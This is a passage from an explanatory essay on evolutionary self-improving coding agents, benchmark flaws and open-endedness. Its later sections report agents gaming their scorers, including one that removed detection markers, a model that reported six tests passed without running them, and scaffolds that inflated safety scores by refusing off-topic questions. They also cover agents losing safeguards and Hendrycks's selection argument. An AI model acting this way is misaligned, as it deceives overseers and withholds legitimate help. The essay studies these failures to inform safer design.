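All of these comparisons depend on the tests measuring what they should. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82). Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, while others checked for features that the task hadn't requested.

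If nobody could solve those 82 problems fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions, which they had presumably seen in training. One Django task requires an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 had learned about it from Django's release notes.

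Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM's best agents on 200 tasks, including that one and three others that OpenAI uses as examples. The initial and evolved agents used the same model and faced the same tests, so this overlap doesn't erase the DGM's gain. A better scaffold might help a model use solutions it remembers, but there is no direct evidence of this because the audit didn't test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The transfer to Polyglot also suggests that much of the improvement was genuine.

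The flaws do make the absolute scores hard to interpret. They matter most near the top of the scale, where many of the tasks still unsolved may be unfair. When strong agents differ by only a few points, the leader may just be better at guessing what the tests require or remembering the answers.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the research institute Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page for the test. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and several recent evolutionary systems use it. But top scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks also rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

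Evolutionary search can exploit gaps in a flawed test. In Oved and colleagues' experiment, two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs on a scheduling problem got winning scores by scheduling only one of 100 transactions, because the test didn't check for dropped transactions.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would give four methods the same total budget, including the cost of testing:

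- evolve a population with an archive
- always edit the best agent so far
- make many separate edits to the initial agent and keep the best result
- leave the initial agent unchanged and make repeated attempts at each task

Researchers would run each method at least five times and give every method the same spending limit per task in the final test. The final tasks would be new, so neither the search nor the model's training could have included them, and engineers would check the tests beforehand. The researchers would retest the agents that held the top score at several points in each run, then repeat the test with a newer model.

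| Result on the new tasks | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Later record-holders do no better than earlier ones | Later records came from luck or from adapting to the search tasks |
| Repeated attempts by the initial agent do as well | Extra computing explains the gain |
| Separate edits do as well | Building on earlier edits added nothing |
| Always editing the best agent does as well | The system didn't need a population |
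| The gain disappears with a newer model | The edits repaired the old model's weaknesses |
| The population leads in most runs and its record-holders keep improving | The population itself sustained the improvement |

Comparing agents on the same tasks would make the results more precise. *ADIAS* (2026) does this by repeatedly drawing random samples of the test tasks, comparing the two agents' scores on each sample, and recording how much the difference varies across samples.

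Detecting small gains requires large tests. In the DGM's logs, a parent and its child typically got different results on 13 of 58 tasks. If two final agents disagreed that often, a 300-task test could reliably detect only differences of about eight percentage points or more. Running each of the four methods five times would cost $440,000 at the DGM's price per run on SWE-bench. Starting with Polyglot would be cheaper, because Zhang and colleagues paid about $5 to test an agent on 60 tasks there, compared with $350 on SWE-bench.

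## Open-endedness and whether these systems have it

A population that improves throughout an experiment might still stop improving in a longer one. Researchers call a system open-ended if it can keep producing new and interesting things indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues subtitled their paper on the DGM "Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents", but whether the DGM fits that description depends on the definition of open-endedness. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) distinguishes conceptions based on variety from those based on complexity. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) notes that the field has no agreed way to measure open-endedness, and that a system can have it to a greater or lesser degree.

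### Unending invention

*Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes life on Earth as the product of a single run of an algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days before they find a solution or get stuck.

On this view, the most open-ended systems create new problems as well as new solutions. Trees evolved as one solution to the problem of survival, and they made it possible for giraffes to survive in a completely different way. Novelty search and MAP-Elites can find many ways to cross a maze or make a robot walk, but they don't create new kinds of challenge, so they soon exhaust the interesting possibilities.

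Stanley and colleagues also list four conditions that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 as necessary for open-endedness. The DGM meets some of them:

| Condition | Does the DGM meet it? |
|---|---|
| Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimum standard before they can reproduce | Yes, since an agent must still be able to edit code |
| New individuals create new opportunities to meet that standard | No, since every agent faces the same test whatever the others do |
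| Individuals decide how and where they interact with the world | Partly, since agents decide how to edit their code, but fixed rules choose the parents and tasks |
| Individuals can in principle grow without limit in size and complexity | Roughly, since code can keep growing, though a model can read only so much at once |

The list is tentative, and Stanley has since relaxed the third condition. Lists like this may also be too easy to satisfy. In 2019, Arend Hintze presented a simple evolving program that he said met every proposed requirement, and argued that researchers should concentrate on defining complexity and diversity. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor (2020) supports the search for better definitions but rejects the suggestion that open-endedness isn't worth studying in its own right.

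### Novel and learnable to an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as programs. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict artifact T, and ℓ(t, T) measures the error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, where E stands for the average over any randomness:

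- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning now, there would always be a more surprising artifact to come. Learnability means that seeing more artifacts always improves the observer's predictions. Suppose a programmer who has studied ten agents mispredicts 30% of the twentieth agent's code and 50% of the fortieth's, which fits novelty. If the programmer mispredicts only 35% of the fortieth's after studying 30 agents, that fits learnability.

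Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and on how long they watch. A series of aircraft designs may be novel and learnable to an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from it and a superintelligent alien would find nothing new in it. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, began to show less novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over roughly that period.

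The novelty condition is weak in one respect, because the error only has to keep rising, however slowly. It could rise from 50% to 55%, 57.5%, 58.75% and so on, never reach 60%, and still satisfy the condition.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can keep producing novel, learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that language-model agents sometimes explored more unusual approaches to machine-learning problems than people had, but this exploration had no more impact on the results.

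### Counting innovations that last

Researchers in artificial life, who build systems that behave like living things, have tried to measure open-endedness from records of what survived. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, attach a counter to each component of a system, such as a genotype, and add one for every time step in which it exists. They then calculate:

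- diversity, the number of components present
- mean activity, the sum of all the counters divided by diversity
- new activity, the sum of the counters that fall within a chosen range, divided by diversity

The range leaves out components so young that they may have survived by chance, and those too old to count as new. If three tools have been in use for 50, 8 and 2 steps, diversity is 3 and mean activity is 20. With a range of 5 to 15, new activity is 8/3, or about 2.7.

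A system has unbounded evolutionary activity if new activity stays positive while total activity grows without limit. To find out how much survival is due to luck, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system in which births and deaths happen at the same times but parents are chosen at random. They found unbounded activity in the fossil record but not in Echo, a simulated ecosystem designed by John Holland.

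Channon later reported in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. In Geb, simulated creatures move around a 20 by 20 grid, where they can mate with or kill each other. Channon criticized how the test used its shadow and revised the test, and Geb passed again. Stanley and colleagues were not satisfied, because anyone watching such systems could see that they fell far short of nature.

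The test would reveal nothing about the DGM if it treated each agent as a component, because the DGM never removes a working agent. Every counter would keep rising whether or not the agent is useful, and a shadow with randomly chosen parents would have identical statistics. It would make more sense to count how long a particular tool stays in use among the agents chosen as parents. But *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions require researchers to choose what to measure in advance, while an open-ended system may produce novelty they didn't anticipate.

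### Four hard cases

| Case | Unending invention? | Novel and learnable? | Unbounded activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number generator | No | No | No, because nothing persists |
| Chess program improving by self-play | No, because the game stays the same | Yes, to strong players for a time | Depends on what one counts |
| DGM run | No, because the tasks stay the same | Perhaps, over a short period | Uninformative if agents are the components |
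| Human science | Yes, so far | Yes, while people can keep up | Probably, if ideas are the components |

Hughes and colleagues discuss a television that shows random noise. An observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching to channels with new, unrelated kinds of noise, the observer keeps being surprised, but having watched the earlier channels doesn't help them predict the next.

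Their example of self-play is the Go program AlphaGo, but the same reasoning applies to chess. The program's moves surprise experts, who can learn from them. A player who already knew the perfect strategy would never be surprised, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn more. Since chess has a finite number of positions, the program must eventually run out of better strategies, though this may take far longer than anyone will observe it.

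In a DGM run, each child keeps most of its parent's code, so seeing earlier agents should help an observer predict later ones. Novelty is less certain, because a programmer might have expected many of the changes. Researchers could test this by showing programmers the first 10, 20 or 40 agents and asking them to predict later ones, though even a clear result would cover only 80 iterations.

Hughes and colleagues give an example from science in which a student reads another laboratory's papers in order. To someone who knows only Newtonian mechanics, Maxwell's equations are hard to predict and quantum mechanics is harder still, but each paper makes the next easier to understand. Because human memory is limited, this can continue only if people keep finding shorter ways to express what they know.

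### Can a search on a fixed benchmark be open-ended?

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a system that starts by solving 40 of 200 tasks can raise its best score at most 160 times. After that, even a better agent can't get a higher score. Under the DGM's rules, an agent with a perfect score can't become a parent.

Designs can keep changing after the score has stopped rising, because many different programs could solve all 200 tasks, and some would be shorter or faster than others. These changes can still count as novelty, which concerns the programs and not their scores. But if nothing selects among the programs, the changes are only random drift, like those in a neutral shadow. If the system selects for speed, that selection drives the improvement, and the benchmark only checks that the programs still work.

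Zhu and Van Roy's definition helps show when a bounded score prevents open-endedness. They ask how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep reaching rewards that require, on average, an amount of information that grows at least in proportion to time.

One of Zhu and Van Roy's examples amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a fixed but unknown amount to a total when it is on. The amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of switches help. An agent chooses which switches to turn on and succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−total)). A total of 5 gives a 99.3% chance of success, and a total of 10 gives 99.995%. The probability never reaches 100%, so the agent always has a reason to learn about more switches. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this environment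 is open-ended even though the reward is bounded.

They also prove that an environment with a finite number of possible actions can't be open-ended, because a limited amount of information can specify the best one. Their proofs cover only simple choice problems, but a fixed benchmark seems closer to the finite case. A file containing a correct patch for each of the 200 tasks would score 100%, so no score requires more information than that file contains. An endless supply of varied tasks would be more like the row of switches.

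Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calls its system for designing optimization algorithms open-ended because one of the system's agents can rewrite itself. The runs last 100 steps and give scores from 0 to 1 on fixed problems, where 1 usually means reaching the known optimum. Self-modification may help a system get closer to 1, but it doesn't supply new problems to work on after that.

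### Bacteria that keep improving in the same flask

Improvement in a constant environment can continue for a very long time. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh growth medium every day. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold between transfers, which takes about 6.6 generations, so 50,000 generations take more than 20 years. Researchers store samples every 500 generations and measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria in competition with their ancestors.

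The bacteria improved in large steps for about 2,000 generations, then much more slowly. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that a power law, which has no upper limit, fits the data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which levels off, so the slowdown may not mean that the bacteria were approaching a limit.

The difference can be hard to detect early on. These two made-up curves start from a fitness of 1:

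| Time | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with a ceiling of 2: 1 + t/(t + 13) | 1.43 | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Power law: (1 + t)^0.15 | 1.43 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.82 | 3.98 |

Both curves slow down, and they are almost identical up to time 50. Under the power law, each later tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by about 1.4. Under the other curve, fitness increases almost no further after time 1,000.

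*What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a power law fitted to only the early part of Lenski's data also predicted later fitness accurately. It attributes the slowing of fitness gains to competition between lineages with different beneficial mutations, and to the same mutation helping a fitter bacterium less. The fit doesn't rule out fitness reaching a limit long after 50,000 generations, and the shape of a fitness curve can depend on how researchers measure fitness.

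A percentage score can grow along a power law only until it reaches 100%. If it started at 20% and grew like the power law in the table, it would reach 100% at about time 46,000. Relative fitness has no such maximum because it compares bacteria with their ancestors. A failure rate could keep falling along a power law without reaching zero, but only with an endless supply of tasks, because the lowest failure rate above zero on 200 tasks is 0.5%.

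An agent population whose improvement slows over 80 iterations therefore isn't necessarily near a ceiling, and such a short run may fit either kind of curve. Continued improvement also doesn't make a system open-ended in Stanley and colleagues' sense. Bacteria that grow ever faster in the same flask are getting better at one problem, whereas the evolution of giraffes required a new problem.

### Tasks that evolve with the agents

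POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, changes the problems as well as the agents. Rui Wang and colleagues presented it in 2019, using simulated walkers that have to cross rough terrain. Each agent is paired with a terrain, and the system repeats three steps:

1. It trains each agent on its own terrain.
2. It makes altered copies of the terrains and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents.
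3. It periodically tries agents on each other's terrains. If a visitor does better than the agent already there, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Suppose a walker on flat ground has settled into a shuffle that no small adjustment improves. A copy moved to terrain with low obstacles has to learn to lift its feet. When it returns to flat ground, it may walk faster than the original, because training on the obstacles helped it escape a local optimum.

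Hughes and colleagues report that POET's agents eventually solved terrains that were impossible to solve by direct optimization, which means training on the hard terrain from the start. This supports the idea that a system can reach some abilities more easily by working on other problems first, though a better method of direct training might still have succeeded. POET can only make terrains that fit its format, so Hughes and colleagues expect it to plateau once its agents can cross all of them.

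A system that can create any task needs a way to avoid pointless ones. An obstacle 31 centimetres high is technically a new task for an agent that has mastered 30-centimetre ones, but few people would find it interesting. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, since the model has learned from human writing what people tend to care about. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), its successor OMNI-EPIC also writes the code for new environments and their rewards, then keeps tasks that are both learnable and interesting.

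Because OMNI-EPIC writes code, it isn't limited to one format as POET is. But it relies on a model to judge what is interesting, and that judgment may be poor for inventions unlike anything in the model's training data. *TerraLingua* argues that prompting a model for novelty builds in an agenda. In its simulated society, language-model agents have no assigned objective and can create texts of any kind.

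### Agents that practise on tasks they generate

Many recent agent systems produce their own training tasks. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes generators that adjust difficulty to the agent's success rate, turn its failed attempts into new tasks, or write a checking program for each task. Socratic-SWE, for example, creates software repair tasks from records of the agent's earlier work.

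Generating tasks doesn't guarantee continued improvement. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, one part of the system proposes problems and another solves them, while the method of checking answers stays fixed. Both systems got worse within three rounds of training.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) is closer to POET. Its system, AC/DC, evolves a population of language models alongside a population of tasks. It uses the models' average pass rates to guide the difficulty of new tasks, and filters out tasks that are impossible or too similar to existing ones. It never selects models by their scores on outside benchmarks. AC/DC comes closer than the DGM to meeting Soros and Stanley's second condition, because more capable models lead the system to create different tasks.

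Benchmarks can also evolve. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (November 2026) describes a system that writes new tasks, and the programs that check them, based on several agents' attempts. Each batch as a whole has to be harder and cover more software operations. Using several agents and repeated attempts keeps one model's one-off mistakes from shaping the test. The system doesn't change the agents, but developers could combine it with an archive of agents like the DGM's.

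Adjusting task difficulty to match the agents' ability would avoid a fixed ceiling but make progress harder to measure. If tasks always adjust so that agents solve half of them, the score stays at 50% whether or not the agents improve. To measure progress, researchers would have to test old and new agents on the same held-out tasks.

### What language models add to Tierra and Avida

Tierra, created by Thomas Ray, and Avida, introduced by Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown, are among the best-known early attempts at open-ended evolution in software. Both contain small programs that copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for computing resources. Researchers hoped that complexity would increase rapidly, but Tierra-like systems did not pass the activity test, and what evolved in them remained modest compared with what has evolved in nature.

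Language models almost entirely remove one limit on open-endedness, which is that random changes to a program usually do nothing useful. A language model can write a whole new tool and adjust the rest of the code to fit. But it also has its own biases, such as a tendency to add back lines that were deleted earlier in the lineage.

Models also greatly expand what a program can usefully do. A Tierra program lives in a small block of memory where there is little to do except copy itself efficiently. A coding agent can use any software it has access to, and its successors can use whatever it builds. Models can help judge which new tasks are worth attempting, though their judgement comes from existing human work.

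However, they do not keep supplying new problems. In this respect, Tierra was closer to natural evolution than the DGM is. Its programs were part of each other's environment, and some evolved into parasites that used other programs' code to copy themselves, which created a new problem for their hosts. DGM agents take their tests separately, so a new agent never changes the tasks for the others.

Tierra also needed no outside test, because a program succeeded by leaving copies of itself. An agent meant to be useful needs a test of usefulness, and someone has to write that test or trust a model to write it. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended by itself, but might recombine ideas in an open-ended way if some external measure could establish which results were valid. Running the code or checking a proof can often provide such a measure in software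 and mathematics. For most other work, finding a measure that remains reliable as the tasks change is an unsolved problem.

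## Selection for traits nobody wanted

An evolving population builds on its highest-scoring variants, so selection favours every heritable trait that raises a variant's chance of becoming a parent, whether or not the designer wanted it. A better editing tool can raise that chance, and so can a change that makes the scoring program record successes that never happened. Zhang and colleagues call the second kind of change objective hacking because it raises the score without achieving what the designer wanted to measure.

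### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price derived while working on the evolution of cooperation between relatives, gives the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in a variant, w is the number of offspring the variant leaves, and a bar marks an average over all the parents. Δz is the difference between a parent's value and the average value of its offspring.

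The first term, the covariance Cov(w, z), describes selection. It is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term describes transmission, which is how the trait changes between parent and child, and gives more weight to parents that leave more offspring.

Suppose 20 of 100 variants exploit a flaw in the scoring program. Each of them leaves three offspring, each of the other 80 leaves one, and the offspring replace their parents.

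| Generation | Exploit the scorer | Don't | Share that exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| 2 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 3 | 540 | 80 | 87% |

To apply the equation, let z be 1 for variants that exploit the scorer and 0 for the rest. The average number of offspring is 1.4 and the covariance is 0.32, so the first term is 0.32/1.4, or 0.23, which is the rise in the share of exploiting variants from 20% to 43%. The second term is zero because every child inherits its parent's value of z.

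The second term matters if edits add or remove the exploit. If later edits disabled it in half of the exploiters' children, only 30 of the 140 variants in generation 1 would have it, or 21%, barely more than the original 20%. An editor that often introduced the exploit by itself would raise the share faster. Even if exploiters left only 1.1 offspring for every one the others left, they would go from 20% to a majority in 15 generations.

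The covariance can also come from what biologists call hitchhiking, where a trait that doesn't improve the score spreads because it is inherited along with one that does. Suppose one edit gives an agent a much better search tool and also deletes the instruction to ask before removing files. The deletion doesn't improve the score, but the agent has many descendants because of the tool, and they all start without the instruction.

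### When the archive keeps the clean ancestors

Exploiters take over more slowly in an archive that never removes anything. After one round, the archive would hold the original 100 variants and their 140 children. Of these 240, 80 (33%) would exploit the scorer. If every variant kept reproducing at its first-round rate, with children matching their parents' rate, the share would be 50% after two rounds and 67% after three. Under the DGM's sampling rule, the exploiters would also lose some of their advantage as their working children accumulated.

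The greater benefit is that variants without the exploit remain available. Once someone discovers the exploit and corrects the scores, the search can continue from one of them. But the system has to choose such a variant, and *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that it may not.

In one experiment, language models tried to improve the efficiency of programs that act only with permission. The original program checks permission before every protected action. A more efficient version remembers the last answer and checks again only when the user's access token changes. Both passed every test. The researchers then changed the service so that permission could disappear while the token stayed the same. The original program still worked, but many of the more efficient ones acted without permission.

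The researchers ran 48 searches with OpenEvolve's database and the DGM's own functions for sampling parents and updating the archive. In 22 of them, an unsafe program stayed in first place because of the old scores, even though the archive also contained a correct program. Retesting the stored programs and updating their scores fixed this.

| After 60 edits | Unsafe on the updated tests | Unsafe on separately written tests |
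|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

The cheaper programs earned their scores fairly, but those scores went out of date when the requirements changed. An archive therefore protects against an unwanted trait only if the system retests old variants after such a change. The last column shows that even up-to-date tests can miss something.

### A perfect score without solving the problem

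Zhang and colleagues observed objective hacking when they used the DGM to fix a fault in its agents. The fault was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without running the tool, when the model's input became very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, scored from 0 to 2, and its final score was the average. An agent earned one point on a task if it invented no tool use, and a second if it also used real tools in every call to the model. The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever a tool actually ran, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

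The run lasted 150 iterations. One variant scored 1.67, the second-highest score, by making real progress on the problem. Its lineage first improved the records of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting any claimed tool call that hadn't taken place. Another variant reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector could no longer find anything even though the model could still invent tool calls.

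The edit replaced the markers with a different way of recording tool use, so it may have been a misguided attempt to tidy the code. Whatever the motive, a system that selected by score would have chosen this variant over the one that had partly solved the problem, and any children would have inherited the missing markers.

While editing themselves, the agents could not see the functions that checked for invented tool use. Zhang and colleagues report that objective hacking was more frequent when agents could see these functions, but give no counts. Hiding them wasn't enough in this case, because the markers were in code the agent could edit. The researchers caught the problem by inspecting the change, which they could trace because the archive records every modification. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over generations.

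### Safety before and after self-modification

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how an agent's safety changes as it modifies its weights, memory, tools or workflow. The clearest comparisons used RedCode-Gen, a set of requests to write harmful code. One agent built up a memory of strategies over three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. AFlow spent 20 iterations improving a workflow for ordinary programming problems.

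| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The safety prompt for the memory agent described the stored strategies as references rather than rules. The prompt for the workflow included an instruction to consider safety when combining answers. Both prompts improved safety, but neither restored it to its original level.

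The models that had trained on their own data also became less safe. In runs of Absolute Zero, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. A memory-based customer service agent was stable until about round 60 of 100, then changed more suddenly. Shortly before the change, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

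When agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, 65.5% of cases were unsafe on average across eight models. This shows that agents write insecure tools, but without an earlier figure for comparison, it doesn't show that their tools become less secure over time.

Most of these changes involved no selection among variants. An agent that accumulates memories has a single lineage, and it becomes less safe as a side effect of learning to complete tasks. AFlow, however, did select workflows by their scores. Its best workflow generated three answers and combined them, which on harmful requests could mean choosing the most detailed and therefore most harmful answer. Selection favoured this step because it had helped with ordinary programming.

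*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of selection by evolving scaffolds under different objectives. It starts from seven human-designed scaffolds, and a language model modifies or combines the best ones of each kind. One version selects only for capability, another for capability and safety, and a third for capability and unsafe answers.

Selecting only for capability had little effect on safety, which rose slightly, so more capable scaffolds didn't tend to be more harmful on this test.

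The version that rewarded unsafe answers produced a scaffold that gave them 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst of the original seven. Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, but the confidence intervals for these two figures overlap. The same run's best scaffold for reading comprehension gave unsafe answers 26.0% of the time, less often than any of the originals. The measurements may also vary more than the intervals indicate, since one of the original scaffolds scored 18% for safety in one experiment and the equivalent of 54% in another.

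### Losing safeguards by chance and by selection

A population can lose a safeguard because nothing favours keeping it, or because variants without it score higher. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) separated these two causes in 411 runs of a system that repeatedly edits one agent's instructions. In most runs, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard in each generation and recorded whether the acceptance rule allowed it. The experiments therefore show how acceptance rules respond to such deletions, but not how often an ordinary editor would propose them.

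In one environment, four overlapping rules stop an agent from using another person's login details. As long as one effective rule remains, deleting another causes almost no additional harm, so a safety test has little to detect. This is what So and colleagues call a "masked" deletion.

These rules had almost no effect on the agent's scores, so only noise determined whether deleting one looked beneficial. Greedy selection, which accepted any child that solved more of 40 tasks than its parent, allowed 48% of the deletions and left five of six agents unprotected. Requiring a statistically significant improvement allowed only 4%, and all six agents stayed protected. By analogy with genetics, So and colleagues call this kind of loss drift.

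In the other environment, an agent has only three steps to delete old files, and the safeguards use up steps. The agent solved 30% of the harmless tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Selection works against the safeguards here, even under a stricter rule that requires a significant improvement before accepting a change. Across all experiments of this type, the stricter rule accepted 9 of the 292 safeguard deletions that brought no clear benefit, but 46 of the 92 that did.

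More accurate testing can make agents more likely to lose a safeguard. When one safeguard reduced task success by 15 percentage points, agents tested on 20 tasks per generation all kept it, while those tested on 40 tasks all lost it. The larger test reduced noise, which made the advantage of deleting the safeguard easier to detect.

Changing the model can reveal masked losses. When agents that still behaved safely with the original model ran with a weaker one, Qwen3-30B, those from the looser acceptance rules misused login details in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for those from the significance test. With two stronger models, the difference was only 2.5 percentage points.

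Agents earned points for saving steps, never for misusing someone's login details or deleting the wrong file, so none of this is selection for harm. Selection for harm would occur only if an evaluator rewarded the harmful behaviour itself, as in the third version of AgentBreeder, or if harmful behaviour were a good way to score points.

### Breeding and natural selection

In all these systems, an evaluator selects which agents to breed from, much as a farmer selects cows. Its mistakes can favor traits nobody wanted, but people can change the criterion, exclude a lineage or stop the breeding.

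Under natural selection, variants spread because they get themselves copied or adopted, as Tierra's programs did, and nobody chooses the parents. An AI agent could also spread without making the copies itself, if users recommended it, companies imitated it or other agents chose to install it. Nobody would be deciding which traits become common overall, even though each person or company might choose carefully.

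An agent can undergo selection twice, first when its developer breeds it and again when other companies choose which released version to copy. Controlling the first stage doesn't guarantee control over the second. For example, a company might breed a sales agent for honesty and high sales, then release several versions. If customers can't detect dishonesty and the least honest version makes the most sales, other companies will copy that one.

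### Does natural selection favour selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most influential AI agents of the future are likely to be selfish. He begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in how widely variants spread.

AI agents seem likely to meet all three conditions. People will want different agents for different jobs, developers base new versions on old ones, and users adopt some agents more than others. Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples, meet the conditions too. But the conditions imply only that some traits will spread, not which ones.

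Hendrycks's next premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense. An agent can be selfish in this sense without intending to be. For example, an agent whose rule is not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of a law-abiding agent, and more. It does better when breaking the law would be useful and it wouldn't be caught.

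One objection is that competition need not reward this. Suppose breaking the law lets an agent gain 10% more users in each period, but it loses all of them if someone catches it. If the chance of being caught is p, it outgrows a law-abiding agent only when

1.1 × (1 − p) > 1

which requires p to be below about 9%. Users may also avoid an agent that could make them liable for its crimes. Honesty and reliability spread if buyers want them and can recognize them. Hendrycks accepts that cooperation evolves in some circumstances, but argues that AI development isn't one of them.

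His definition of selfishness also covers very different behaviors. He says that an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs as selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Useful agents could easily spread while being selfish in this sense. Their spread wouldn't show that agents that deceive people or seek power will spread too, and the argument's conclusion is alarming only if they do.

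The last premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to let AI systems make more decisions with less supervision, until human intentions have little influence on which designs survive.

One objection is that developers choose what to copy. A company can train one model, run millions of instances of it and replace them all with a new version, so it seems able to select against selfishness as a breeder could. Hendrycks would answer that a company under pressure isn't free to choose. If careful developers lose their customers to careless ones, competition determines which agents get copied. He also points out that an agent can spread by merely appearing useful, which a developer who relies on test scores might fail to detect.

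The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much freedom competition leaves developers, and how well they and their customers can detect bad traits. Hendrycks concedes that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition and block natural selection. The experiments support parts of his argument. The DGM agent without markers shows that an agent that appears to succeed can score better than one that partly succeeds. Work by So and colleagues shows that selection removes safeguards that reduce performance. But these were bred agents in small experiments, and the capability-only version of AgentBreeder showed no general tendency towards harm.

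### Making safety part of the score

If selection removes whatever the score doesn't measure, one remedy is to include safety in the score. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* suggests adding safety tests to the benchmark that each agent takes before it can edit its successor. Few systems do this. Liu and colleagues, for example, warn that a bad self-edit can persist in an agent's descendants, but they didn't audit the safety of the agents they evolved.

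AgentBreeder tried it with three different capability tests. The original seven scaffolds scored 18% to 41% on safety and 85% to 87% on a separate helpfulness test. The last column gives their range on each capability test in brackets.

| Evolved scaffold | Safety | Helpfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, safest | 86.0% | 83.6% | 62.0% (61–78%) |
| General knowledge, safest | 84.4% | 76.0% | 84.0% (78–82%) |
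| Graduate science, safest | 95.2% | 49.6% | 31.2% (28–32%) |
| Graduate science, best overall | 49.2% | 86.8% | 36.8% (28–32%) |

Selection for safety clearly worked in the first two runs, although the scaffold from the first run was much worse at reading comprehension than the best original. In the third run, the scaffold with the highest safety score was hacking that score. Rosser and Foerster found that such scaffolds can score well by refusing any question outside their subject. After excluding them, they chose a scaffold that was only about eight points safer than the best original.

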